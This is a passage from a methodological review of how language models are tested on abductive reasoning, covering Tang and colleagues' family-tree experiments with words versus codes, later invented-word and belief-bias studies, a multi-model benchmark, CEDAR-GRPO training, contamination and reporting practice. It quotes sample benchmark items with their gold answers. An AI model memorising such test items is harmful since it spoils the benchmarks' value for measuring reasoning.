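A language model is a reasonable judge when there is no explicit theory, as with the story about Jenny's messy house, and there are too many answers for people to read them all. People should still grade a sample to show how often the judge agrees with them. When a theory exists and a program can parse the answers, a judge model only adds a source of error that a prover would avoid.

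### Which scoring suits which task

| Task | Main score | Worth reporting as well |
|---|---|---|
| Premise selection | Proof accuracy if the gold list is complete; otherwise a prover plus a check for unnecessary premises | Share of unreadable answers |
| One missing fact, small vocabulary | Set-level exact match if the prompt asks for every answer; a prover or single-answer match if it asks for one | F1 for lists |
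| Several missing facts or rules | A prover plus a measure of parsimony | Exact match, which catches overly broad rules |
| Missing exceptions | A solver plus the number of extra exceptions | Formula size and validity on unseen worlds |
| Choice between supplied hypotheses | Share of correct choices | Agreement among people on the same items |
| Many hypotheses for the same observations | Consistency and diversity | A measure of simplicity |
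| Free-form explanation without a theory | Human judges, or a judge model if there are too many answers | The judge model's agreement with people |

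## Testing whether models follow the rules or the meaning of the words

A model can give a correct proof without using the rules in the theory. If the observation is that Fabian is Helga's grandfather, anyone who speaks English can pick out the two parent facts that explain it without reading the rule about grandfathers. To test how much language models rely on this kind of knowledge, Tang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the same family trees in two versions, one with words such as "parent" and one with codes such as "r1" in their place. The scores date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but nobody seems to have settled how much newer models rely on the meaning of the words in abduction.

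### One family in words and in codes

The trees come from a generator that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2018) describe in *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks*. The generator starts with one person and repeatedly adds a parent or child of somebody chosen at random. It stops at 26 people, or earlier by chance, and limits both the depth and the branching of each tree to five.

Tang and colleagues sampled ten family trees, each with 26 people, about 35 basic facts and 300 inferred facts, though the tree they print has 27 people. The basic facts cover parenthood and sex. The inferred facts cover 28 relations, from mother to second cousin, and any of these facts can serve as an observation.

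Each relation has exactly one rule, so a model can find the right rule just by matching a word or code. Finding the facts is harder. The rule for second cousins, for example, has seven conditions and involves seven people.

Here is the rule for mothers in three versions. The third comes from a separate experiment, in which Tang and colleagues shuffled the family words so that the rules contradicted common sense.

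| Version | Rule | Observation | Facts that explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family words | If A is a parent of B and is female, A is B's mother | Laura is mother of Fabian | Laura is parent of Fabian; Laura is female |
| Codes | If r1(A, B) and r44(A), then r4(A, B) | r4(Laura, Fabian) | r1(Laura, Fabian); r44(Laura) |
| Conflicting words | If A is a brother of B and is male, A is B's sister | Laura is sister of Fabian | Laura is brother of Fabian; Laura is male |

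The coded version keeps people's names. In a side test on deduction, ChatGPT answered 69.3% of questions correctly with the original words, 63.6% with codes for people's names and 54.5% with codes for relations, so most of the useful meaning was in the relation words.

Tang and colleagues also tried random strings of letters, but ChatGPT tended to treat them as misspelt words, which was less of a problem with numbered codes. It read "ntoea", which stood for "female", as "not outgoing", and "atis", which stood for "male", as "artist". It then reasoned about friendships and artistic rivalries that were not in the theory.

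### The prompt and a worked example

In the abduction prompt, the rules are numbered L1 to L28 and the facts F1, F2 and so on. The model must select "one single logical rule and a few facts" that explain a statement, and answer with their numbers. Tang and colleagues used this prompt alone (zero-shot), with "Let's think step by step" added, and with five worked examples they wrote by hand.

One of the worked examples explains the statement r7(Fabian, Helga):

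1. It chooses rule L6: if r1(A, B), r1(B, C) and r43(A), then r7(A, C).
2. It cites F13, r1(Fabian, Thomas); F21, r1(Thomas, Helga); and F39, r43(Fabian).
3. It matches Fabian to A, Thomas to B and Helga to C, so all three conditions hold.
4. It gives the final answer: L6, F13, F21 and F39.

In family terms, Fabian is Thomas's parent, Thomas is Helga's parent and Fabian is male, so Fabian is Helga's grandfather. The difficult part is finding Thomas, but the example doesn't show how, because the right facts just appear in step 2. All five examples are about the same family as the question, and their rules have only two or three conditions.

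### What the two models scored

The table shows proof accuracy, which requires the chosen rule and facts to match a gold proof exactly.

| Model | Prompt | Family words (%) | Codes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 27.3 | 25.0 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4 | "Step by step" | 33.4 | 31.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4 | Worked examples | 69.2 | 44.2 | +25.0 |
| ChatGPT | Zero-shot | 2.9 | 1.5 | +1.4 |
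| ChatGPT | "Step by step" | 3.4 | 4.9 | −1.5 |
| ChatGPT | Worked examples | 21.8 | 18.2 | +3.6 |

A simple logic program scored 100% by looking up the rule for the relation in question and searching the facts for every chain of people that satisfied it.

Only one of the six differences is large. When GPT-4 was given worked examples, it scored 25 points higher with family words than without them. When it had no examples, the words made little difference. Other mistakes, such as omitting a person's sex or citing an unnecessary fact, may have been common without examples and hidden any benefit from the words. Tang and colleagues do not break down the errors, so this explanation is only a guess.

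The ChatGPT scores with worked examples are doubtful. The main table gives 21.8% with family words and 18.2% with codes, but an appendix that lists the ten trees separately gives averages of 9.77% and 9.81%. The appendix averages match the scores listed there, and the paper does not explain the difference from the main table. In the appendix, ChatGPT did better with family words on five trees, better with codes on four, and equally well on one. The paper has no similar list for GPT-4's abduction scores, so readers can't check whether its 25-point difference appears on each tree or only on some.

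### Smaller trees

Tang and colleagues suspected that the length of the input was hiding the effect of the words, so they repeated the test on smaller trees of about 12 people, using the "step by step" prompt. The full-tree scores in this comparison appear to come from a single tree.

| Model | Small trees, words (%) | Small trees, codes (%) | Full tree, words (%) | Full tree, codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
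| GPT-4 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT | 5.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Moving to smaller trees nearly doubled GPT-4's score with family words and raised it by almost 15 points with codes. This suggests that much of its difficulty was in finding the right facts among many irrelevant ones. But a small family also has fewer distant relatives, so the rules with many conditions probably come up less often. A cleaner test would keep the same observations and add or remove unrelated people.

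Tang and colleagues did something close to this for induction. On one tree with codes, ChatGPT worked out 2 of 28 rules from the full list of facts, but 19 of 28 when the researchers gave it only the relevant facts. Narrowing the facts in this way made little difference in deduction. It would not work for premise selection, because the relevant facts are most of the answer.

Tang and colleagues also conclude from the smaller trees that family words still help. GPT-4 did better with the words than without them, but ChatGPT did worse. The percentages fit a test of 92 items, on which GPT-4 solved 55 with words and 43 with codes, while ChatGPT solved 5 with words and 9 with codes. GPT-4's 12-item difference is suggestive, but chance could account for much of it.

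### Differences besides the words

The two versions did not differ only in vocabulary. Tang and colleagues wrote the family words in English sentences and the codes in logical notation, because each seemed to work better that way. This choice can change the result considerably. In deduction on one tree, ChatGPT's zero-shot scores were:

| Notation | Family words (%) | Codes (%) | Difference (points) |
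|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences | 69.3 | 49.0 | 20.3 |
| Logical notation | 61.4 | 52.6 | 8.8 |

The words helped more than twice as much in English as in logical notation. For abduction, Tang and colleagues report no scores for family words in logical notation, so it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-4's 25-point difference came from the notation.

A second problem is the wording error in the English rules, a stray letter at the end of each rule. One of ChatGPT's answers suggests that the letter was in the prompts and was not only a printing error. ChatGPT had to decide whether Lea was Emilia's granddaughter, given that Emilia is Alina's parent and Alina is Lea's parent. With the rule supplied, it repeated the error when it restated the condition for being "a granddaughter of D", and it answered incorrectly. Without the rule, it answered correctly.

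Tang and colleagues cite this case, and scores of 78.2% without rules and 72.7% with them, as evidence that models use their own knowledge more effectively than supplied rules. A simpler explanation is that the supplied rule was wrong. If the abduction prompts contained the same errors, only the coded version had rules that a model could follow literally. GPT-4 would then have needed to know what the family words mean to correct the rules. That would support the view that it used the words' meaning, but would make its score of 69.2% a poor measure of how well it follows rules.

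Codes do not seem to lower scores by themselves. Tang and colleagues also replaced words with codes in ProofWriter's deduction questions, where a sentence like "The squirrel needs the dog" gives no useful hint about the answer. ChatGPT's zero-shot scores on the simplest questions were 69.0% with the original words and 69.1% with codes, and the scores differed by no more than 1.5 points at greater depths. This fits the idea that words help when their ordinary meaning points to the answer.

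The paper's title calls language models "semantic reasoners rather than symbolic reasoners", which is too strong for the abduction results. After seeing five examples, GPT-4 found an exact proof for 44.2% of the coded observations, far above the roughly 4% that informed guessing would score on the example about Samuel and Alina. GPT-4 could evidently apply some rules with meaningless terms, though much less reliably than a logic program.

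### When the words contradict the rules

Conflicting words are a more demanding test than codes, because a model that relies on their ordinary meaning should get the answer wrong. Tang and colleagues report this condition for deduction and induction, but not abduction. Their deduction scores for one tree, with worked examples, were:

| Version | GPT-4 (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Family words, with rules | 90.0 | 71.8 |
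| Family words, without rules | 90.4 | 70.1 |
| Conflicting words | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Codes | 67.6 | 53.7 |

Guessing would give about 50%. Both models did about as well without the rules as with them, so a high score with family words is weak evidence that a model can follow rules. This result is the paper's strongest evidence for its main claim.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that models do worse with conflicting words than with codes. ChatGPT did, but GPT-4 scored almost 6 points higher with conflicting words. In induction, GPT-4 did worse with conflicting words by one rule out of 28. Tang and colleagues include an abduction prompt without the rules but report no scores for it.

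In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested how beliefs affect abduction. In one item, the rule is that everything that was in the bag is white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The model has to choose one of three answers: the balls were in the bag, they were not, or neither is a good explanation. They combined 27 sets of terms with eight logical patterns to make 216 items, and "neither" is correct for half of them.

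They classed 66 items as consistent with common sense, such as those with the rule that people who had a fun time are smiling. Another 66 contradict it, for example by stating that everything made in "the sweet restaurant" is spicy. The rest are neutral.

| Model | Prompt | Rule fits common sense (%) | Rule contradicts it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 47.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4 | Worked examples | 31.8 | 19.7 |
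| Llama 3 70B | Zero-shot | 45.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Worked examples | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zero-shot | 42.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Worked examples | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot | 31.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Worked examples | 33.3 | 22.7 |

Every model did worse when the rule contradicted common sense, which is some evidence of a belief effect in abduction. But the eight comparisons reuse the same items, and GPT-4's zero-shot difference is only eight items. Negation might also explain part of the difference. GPT-4 tended to choose a negative hypothesis whenever the rule or observation contained "no" or "not", so the comparison would be unfair if the rules that contradict common sense contained more negations.

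Most of these scores also come from models that could barely do the task. Guessing among the three options gives 33%, and in the zero-shot test GPT-4 never chose "neither" on the 108 items where that was the correct answer. Its answers matched the correct answers to the corresponding deduction problems more often (51.9%) than the correct abductive answers (41.7%). Only Llama 3 70B with worked examples did well overall, and its two scores differ by a single item.

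All four models were already old when the paper appeared. The results don't show whether a model that understands the task still has a belief bias.

### What happens in newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the family-tree abduction test on a recent model. The closest newer test, from Pashby's *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), is of deduction and uses 500 kinship problems in two versions. In one version, for instance, the model reads that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is Eric's parent, and has to say how Julia is related to Eric. The other version defines invented words, such as "wug" for siblings and "nuk" for parent, and uses them to state the same facts, so Julia is Eric's aunt in both.

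Pashby tested four models with no visible reasoning before the answer, then allowed up to 512 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words, no reasoning (%) | Invented words, no reasoning (%) | Ordinary words, with reasoning (%) | Invented words, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
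| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

When they had to answer immediately, all four models did better with ordinary words than with invented ones. The difference was smallest in Qwen3.8-Max, and it came mostly from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those problems, the model's scores with the two kinds of words were 98.6% and 97.2%. A short reasoning budget nearly eliminated the difference in the other three models, mainly by raising their scores with invented words.

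Some of the errors with invented words were elementary. In one problem, Adam is married to Kevin and Iris is Kevin's parent, which makes Adam her son-in-law. All four models answered correctly when the problem used ordinary words, but with invented words three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and one answered "brother-in-law".

Some of the difference came from the form of the answers. Only 253 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 answers with invented words were on the list of accepted relations, compared with 394 with ordinary words. In a follow-up with harder problems and no reasoning budget, Pashby showed the models this list. The advantage of ordinary words fell from 35.6 to 4.0 points for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3.8-27B went from scoring 11.6 points higher with ordinary words to scoring 9.8 points lower.

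Pashby's test is easier than Tang and colleagues' because it defines the invented words, so a model can translate them back into English. It also supplies no rules, which means a model must already know that a parent's sister is an aunt. The results therefore show that unfamiliar words are harder to use, especially without time to reason, but they don't show whether a model can follow a rule it has never seen.

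Other recent work studies how beliefs affect deduction. Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same tendency in language models. A 2026 competition also addressed this tendency, using syllogisms, which are short arguments from two premises. It rewarded systems for judging validity accurately and for not letting an argument's believability affect their judgments (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026).

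One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found that Qwen 3 4B was still strongly affected by believability, though this is a small model and the result may not apply to the best ones. According to the paper, the competition's test set was also small and its ranking formula very sensitive, so an accurate system with little bias could lose many points by chance.

Misleading words may cause trouble even for models that reason at length. *Semantic Deception* (2025) replaced digits and arithmetic signs with new symbols, some of which were real words with misleading associations, and asked four models, two of them reasoning models, to do simple sums. The misleading associations markedly lowered the reasoning models' scores, and the paper suggests that writing out steps may have made the problem worse. But reasoning helped a great deal in Pashby's test. One plausible explanation is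 that "wug" has no familiar meaning, so a model only has to look up its definition, while a misleading word keeps suggesting the wrong one.

Replacing words with symbols can also help. *Meta-Reasoning* (2024) had a model first convert a problem into generic symbols, which gave more accurate answers than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly reduced the effect of beliefs by rewriting syllogisms in an abstract form. These results are compatible with Tang and colleagues' findings. Removing the ordinary meaning of the words made their family-tree task harder because that meaning pointed to the right answer, whereas in a syllogism with an unbelievable conclusion it points to the wrong one.

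*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also provides evidence from inside a model that it can handle abstract patterns. The paper traces how Llama 3 70B completes sequences that follow a simple rule. The first of three stages appears to convert the words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to one another. This finding counts against the idea that models only follow word meanings. It doesn't contradict the differences in scores, because a model with such a mechanism could still do better with familiar words.

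### A version of the test for current models

A new test of abduction could avoid most of these problems by giving each item in several versions that differ only in vocabulary: family words, codes, codes with definitions, and conflicting words. All the versions should use the same notation, and somebody should check the rules in the actual prompts. Sun and Saparov use invented categories to keep real-world knowledge out of their items, but without a matching version in real words, they can't measure how much that knowledge would have helped.

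It would be useful to report how many items a model solved in only one version, because these counts are much more convincing than averages from two different sets of items. Gemma 4 26B, for example, solved 135 of Pashby's problems only when they used ordinary words and 2 only when they used invented ones.

The test should include missing facts as well as premise selection. Suppose the theory uses the conflicting words and states that Laura is male, and that anyone who is male and someone's brother is that person's sister. The observation is that Laura is Fabian's sister. A model that follows the rule will answer "Laura is brother of Fabian". One that follows the ordinary meaning of "sister" might answer that Laura is female, or that the two have the same parents. Even a wrong answer would then show which meaning the model had used.

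## Running the test: how prompts, model size and training change the score

Scores on an abduction test can depend on more than vocabulary. In Salimi and colleagues' benchmark for their 2026 survey, GPT-5.4 solved 99.6% of AbductionRules items but only 21.5% of ProofWriter items, though both tests involve finding facts missing from a small theory. Most of that gap seems to come from the choice of items, the instructions and the scoring rule.

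### Eleven models on three tests

Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models, from the small Qwen2.5 3B to GPT-5.4. They wrote one prompt for each test, without worked examples, and used it for every model. They set the temperature to 0, so that each model always chose its most likely next token.

They used 250 AbductionRules items about animals, 400 ProofWriter items from D5-Ab (80 from each proof depth from one to five), and 250 items from NeuLR. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed NeuLR in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* to prevent models from relying on the meaning of words. Xu and colleagues took existing problems, using ProofWriter for the abductive ones, and replaced names, species and properties with random strings. "Bob" might become "NPuF52pT" and "big" might become "ADPPT01mx", with a prefix showing the type of word. NeuLR has 1,000 abductive items,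 which take one to five reasoning steps.

| Model | AbductionRules (%) | NeuLR (%) | ProofWriter, exact list (%) | ProofWriter, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2 | 15.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 9.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.2 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8 | 31.2 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 10.8 | 1.5 | 17.8 |
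| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 42.8 | 7.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.2 | 38.0 | 4.7 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.4 | 45.6 | 5.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 52.4 | 14.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 70.8 | 21.5 | 61.6 |

With 250 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. On NeuLR, DeepSeek-V3.2 leads Llama 3.1 70B by only seven items, which could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4 leads GPT-4o by 46. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table, is no longer among the strongest available, so the best current models would probably score higher.

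### Why ProofWriter looks so much harder

Every model scored higher on NeuLR's abductive items than on ProofWriter's, even though the NeuLR items are ProofWriter items with meaningless strings in them, which should make them harder if anything. The most likely reason is that the NeuLR prompt requires only one missing fact, while the ProofWriter prompt requires all of them and an incomplete list gets no credit.

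The survey probably also made the lists longer by sampling equal numbers of ProofWriter items from each depth, since most missing facts in ProofWriter's own test sets are shallow. A deep missing fact often comes with shallower ones, because the conclusions between it and the observation would also complete a proof. Suppose the theory about the quiet cat had a third rule, that shy things are timid, and the observation were that the cat is timid. "The cat is shy", "the cat is small" and "the cat is young" would each complete a proof, at depths of one, two and three. A model that found each fact 80% of the time, and never added a wrong one, would complete a list of one fact 80% of the time but a list of five only 33% of the time.

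GPT-5.4's F1 score of 61.6 suggests that many of its failures were near misses. If this score is an average over items, its imperfect lists averaged about 51. A model would get roughly that score for finding one of three missing facts, or for finding the only missing fact and adding two wrong ones.

Salimi and colleagues suggest that ProofWriter is harder partly because an item can have several plausible answers instead of a single canonical one. But the gold list includes all the answers and the models are told to give them all, so the difficulty is in finding every answer. An easy way to check would be to ask the same models for one fact and accept any on the list.

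The "None" option may also have caused problems. The prompt tells models to answer "None" if no single fact works, but the sample probably contains no such items, because it was chosen by proof depth and an item with no missing fact has no proof depth. A program that always answered "None" would score about 30% on the full D3-Ab test set, but probably zero on this sample.

AbductionRules is easier because the model has to supply only one fact, the proof applies only one rule, and the wording can make the answer easier to guess. These differences are large enough that an average over the three tests would mean very little.

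The secondary scores can also mislead, as word overlap does on AbductionRules. For NeuLR, the survey reports the character-by-character similarity between the model's answer and the gold answer. Qwen2.5 3B scored 61.7 on this measure, although only 10.0% of its answers were right.

### What the instructions leave out

Some gold answers in AbductionRules disprove the observation instead of explaining it, because Young and colleagues ask for the fact that would prove or disprove it. Suppose a squirrel is quiet and kind, and anything smart, quiet and kind is round. If the observation is "The squirrel is not round", the gold answer can be "The squirrel is smart", which disproves the observation.

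The survey prompted models only for a fact that would make the statement provable, so a model that followed the prompt literally could not answer correctly here. The survey filtered its AbductionRules items, and GPT-5.4 missed only one of the 250, so the sample probably had few or no items of this kind. The same prompt might produce much lower scores on the whole dataset. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models in abduction, used a prompt that mentions both possibilities and tells the model to be careful with negation.

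In the first NeuLR prompt, Xu and colleagues gave the model a context and a fact and told it to "generate a short missing fact", but did not state that the new fact should make the given one derivable. Without worked examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 6.9%, ChatGPT 11.5% and Google's Bard 7.6%. One worked example raised text-davinci-003 to 18.5% but lowered ChatGPT to 6.7%. These models were weak by today's standards, but they may have failed some problems because the prompt did not make the task clear.

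Xu and colleagues also asked models for a single fact on the original ProofWriter items and judged the answers by meaning, whereas the survey requires a complete list. Scores on "ProofWriter abduction" from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

When a test asks for one fact, a model can lose credit for a correct answer that the answer key doesn't list. For example, both "small" and "young" explain why the quiet cat is shy, and NeuLR's abductive items come from a dataset with many such cases. Anyone using NeuLR should run a prover on the answers marked wrong before treating them as errors.

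### Room to reason

The survey's prompts for all three of these tests include an instruction to output only the missing facts and not to explain. Some models can still do hidden reasoning before they answer. The published protocol gives the temperature but no reasoning budget, so it is unclear how much reasoning GPT-5.4 did, and its 21.5% on ProofWriter doesn't show how well it could do with plenty of time.

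A comparison on NeuLR suggests that asking for reasoning in the prompt changes the score a lot. The scores for prompts that ask for reasoning come from the CEDAR-GRPO paper and were measured before any training.

| Model | Prompt | NeuLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer only | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning first | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Answer only | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Reasoning first | 35.0 |

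Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly three times as high when it reasoned first, and Qwen3 4B did about as well as a model eight times its size. The survey and CEDAR-GRPO used different samples (250 and 400 items), but chance is very unlikely to explain the change in Llama's score. The instructions might explain it, because the CEDAR-GRPO prompt also describes how to find the answer: work backwards from the conclusion, find a rule that could produce it, and check which of its conditions is missing. A fair test of reasoning at length would let the model reason first without giving it this method.

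Older results are less encouraging. Chain-of-thought prompting with one worked example raised text-davinci-003's NeuLR score from 18.5% to 22.0%, but changed ChatGPT's and Bard's by less than a point. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered scores on established abduction tests more often than it raised them.

In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave models a formal system and a possibly altered copy, and asked which rules had changed. Models often detected that something had changed but struggled to identify what. Larger reasoning budgets helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The result may not carry over to NeuLR or ProofWriter, because finding changed rules may be much harder than finding one missing fact.

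### Model size

Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Between Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B, scores rose from 20.0% to 86.8% on AbductionRules and from 10.0% to 43.2% on NeuLR. The survey found the same general pattern on most of its other tasks.

Model size is a poor predictor of score across model families. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 8B on AbductionRules (68.0% to 57.2%) but did worse on NeuLR (10.8% to 16.8%). DeepSeek-V3.2 has far more parameters than the 70B models, but it scored only slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B on NeuLR and lower on ProofWriter.

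The choice of test also determines whether an effect of model size is visible. Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 8B both scored zero on exact ProofWriter lists, so that measure cannot distinguish between them. On AbductionRules, GPT-5.4 scored so close to the maximum that a better model could barely beat it. NeuLR separates the strong models best, under the survey's conditions at least.

### Training models to explain

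In earlier work, T5 models trained on AbductionRules or ProofWriter scored very high on items like those in their training data. CEDAR-GRPO is an attempt to train abduction as a skill that carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

It uses reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes four answers with its reasoning, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward is the average of three numbers:

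- Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- Coverage is the share of the details in the observation that the reasoning accounts for.
- Directionality is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and reasons back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed or unclear.

A program checks correctness, and a separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges the other two. Suppose an observation has three details:

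| Final answer | Details covered | Direction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | Explanation to evidence | 0.33 |
| Right | 2 | Mixed | 0.72 |
| Right | 3 | Evidence to explanation | 1 |
| Wrong | 3 | Evidence to explanation | 0.67 |

A wrong answer can therefore receive twice the reward of a right one if the judge rates its reasoning higher. The directionality score is also a questionable measure of good abduction. To check that "the cat is young" explains why the cat is shy, a reasoner has to assume that the cat is young and derive that it is shy, but the reward discourages reasoning in that direction.

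Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. They drew 1,920 training items and 480 validation items from seven sources. Three sources required the model to produce a hypothesis: a missing fact from AbductionRules, a cipher, or a rule that transforms lists of numbers. The other four required it to choose or judge, for example by picking the more likely of two causes. One of these four tasks, picking the sentences that support a hypothesis, is similar to premise selection.

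They then tested the models on 3,800 items from 11 tasks that were not in the training mixture. Every model improved on every task, by 7.4 points on average. Rewarding only correct answers gave 4.7 of those points, and the two judged rewards added the other 2.7.

They also varied the training for two of the models. The table shows the average change in points over the 11 tasks, and the score on NeuLR, the task closest to the tests discussed here. "DeepSeek 7B" is short for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

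| Training | Qwen3 4B, average change | Qwen3 4B, NeuLR (%) | DeepSeek 7B, average change | DeepSeek 7B, NeuLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0 | – | 31.5 |
| Full reward | +8.2 | 40.5 | +7.3 | 35.5 |
| Correctness only | +5.9 | 38.8 | +3.8 | 33.0 |
| Correctness and coverage | +6.4 | 39.0 | +4.3 | 33.8 |
| Correctness and directionality | +6.3 | 40.0 | +3.9 | 33.8 |
| Full reward, producing hypotheses only | +5.4 | 40.3 | +2.8 | 41.3 |
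| Full reward, choosing and judging only | +4.5 | 35.0 | +3.1 | 33.3 |
| Imitating written reasoning | −0.4 | 33.3 | −0.4 | 33.3 |
| Correctness only, general reasoning problems | −0.8 | 37.8 | −1.7 | 34.3 |

Training models to choose and judge explanations barely changed their NeuLR scores, but training them to produce explanations helped Qwen3 4B as much as the full mixture did, and helped DeepSeek 7B considerably more than the mixture. This fits the distinction between generating and selecting hypotheses, but the models may simply have become better at this particular format, since the training included AbductionRules, whose items look much like NeuLR's apart from the vocabulary.

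The largest gain was on 250 murder mysteries, where training raised DeepSeek 7B from 26.4% to 57.2%. In the survey, which used the same stories, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.8% and 52.4% when answering directly without training. In the CEDAR-GRPO study, the same two models started at only 23.2% and 24.8%, and training brought them to 46.8% and 53.2%. Qwen3 8B therefore finished 8 points below its survey score, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a point above its own. Something in the new setup must have lowered the starting scores. It may have been the prompt, which numbers the suspects from 0, so a model that counts from 1 would name the wrong person. Or the models may have run out of space while reasoning, before they gave an answer. In either case, much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form.

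Four of the 11 tasks were controls that do not involve abduction, such as predicting an effect from a cause. The controls improved by an average of 7.2 points for Qwen3 4B and 5.2 for DeepSeek 7B. The abductive and related tasks, excluding the murder mysteries, improved by an average of 5.5 and 4.8 points across six tasks. The choice of training problems mattered, since training on general reasoning problems lowered the average, but the improvement does not look specific to abduction.

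The researchers also report that the models' reasoning changed. For DeepSeek 7B, coverage rose from 33.1% to 52.9%, and a score for ruling out rival explanations, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.79 to 1.29. They acknowledge that language models judged the reasoning in both training and this evaluation, and they recommend human checks. It is unknown whether the method would help much larger models.

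### Items a model may have seen before

Every model in the survey came out years after AbductionRules and ProofWriter. Anyone can download Young and colleagues' AbductionRules data, including the test items, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) includes 23,100 AbductionRules training items in a larger collection of logical reasoning problems, so a developer could easily train on them without meaning to prepare for this test.

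Exposure can help a model memorize the answers to test items or learn the format from similar items. Learning the format is harder to rule out and may matter more, since the small T5 models became nearly perfect on AbductionRules through practice alone. GPT-5.4's 99.6% could therefore reflect general reasoning ability, practice on the format, or both. But exposure does not guarantee a high score. ProofWriter has been public even longer, and no model in the survey got a quarter of its lists right.

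Xu and colleagues created NeuLR partly because models' training data may overlap with popular tests. Random strings prevent a model from reusing a memorized ProofWriter answer unchanged, but once a test is public, its own items can end up in training data too. If a program generates the items, a tester can easily address this by creating new theories with new strings for each run, recomputing the gold answers with a prover, and comparing the scores with those on the public items. Much lower scores on the new items would suggest that exposure had helped, provided that the new items were as hard as the public ones.

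### What a report of the test should state

1. The full prompt, including whether it asks for one answer or all of them, whether the new fact may disprove the observation, and whether "None" is allowed.
2. The dataset version, the split, any filters, and the number of items at each proof depth and with zero, one or several gold answers.
3. The scoring rule, how the program reads answers, and the share of answers it could not read.
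4. The exact model version and settings, including the temperature and any compression of the model's weights.
5. The reasoning budget, and how often the model ran out of it before answering.
6. The number of worked examples, where they came from, and whether they describe a method for finding the answer.
7. Any known training on the same dataset or on similar items, and the score on newly generated ones.
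8. The scores of a simple program that does no reasoning and of a logic program that solves the items exactly.
9. The margin of error, the number of runs, and the answer to each item, so that others can rescore them.

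## Comparing abduction with deduction fairly

Tang and colleagues conclude that language models are better at deduction than at abduction. When the prompts used family words and included worked examples, GPT-4 got 91.1% of their deduction questions right but found an exact proof for only 69.2% of the observations in their abduction task. These percentages aren't directly comparable because guessing works much better on the deduction task. There, the model reads the family's facts and rules and decides whether a statement such as "Lisa is aunt of Bob" is true, so guessing scores about 50%. In the abduction task, it has to name the rule and the facts that prove the statement, so guessing scores almost nothing.

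### Correcting for guessing

A simple formula puts both scores on a scale where guessing is worth zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing right. Its score is then k + (1 − k) × c, and solving for k gives:

k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's deduction score is (0.911 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 82.2%, still above the abduction score of 69.2%. The abduction score needs almost no correction. Even if the chance level is set at 3.6%, the success rate of a crude program that picks facts about the right people, the score falls only to 68.0%.

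The table shows Tang and colleagues' family-tree deduction scores, corrected with the formula, for the three prompts they also used for abduction. The "lead" is the corrected deduction score minus the abduction score for the same model and prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Deduction, words (%) | Corrected | Lead | Deduction, codes (%) | Corrected | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 79.2 | 58.4 | +31.1 | 68.8 | 37.6 | +12.6 |
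| GPT-4 | "Step by step" | 86.2 | 72.4 | +39.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | +11.0 |
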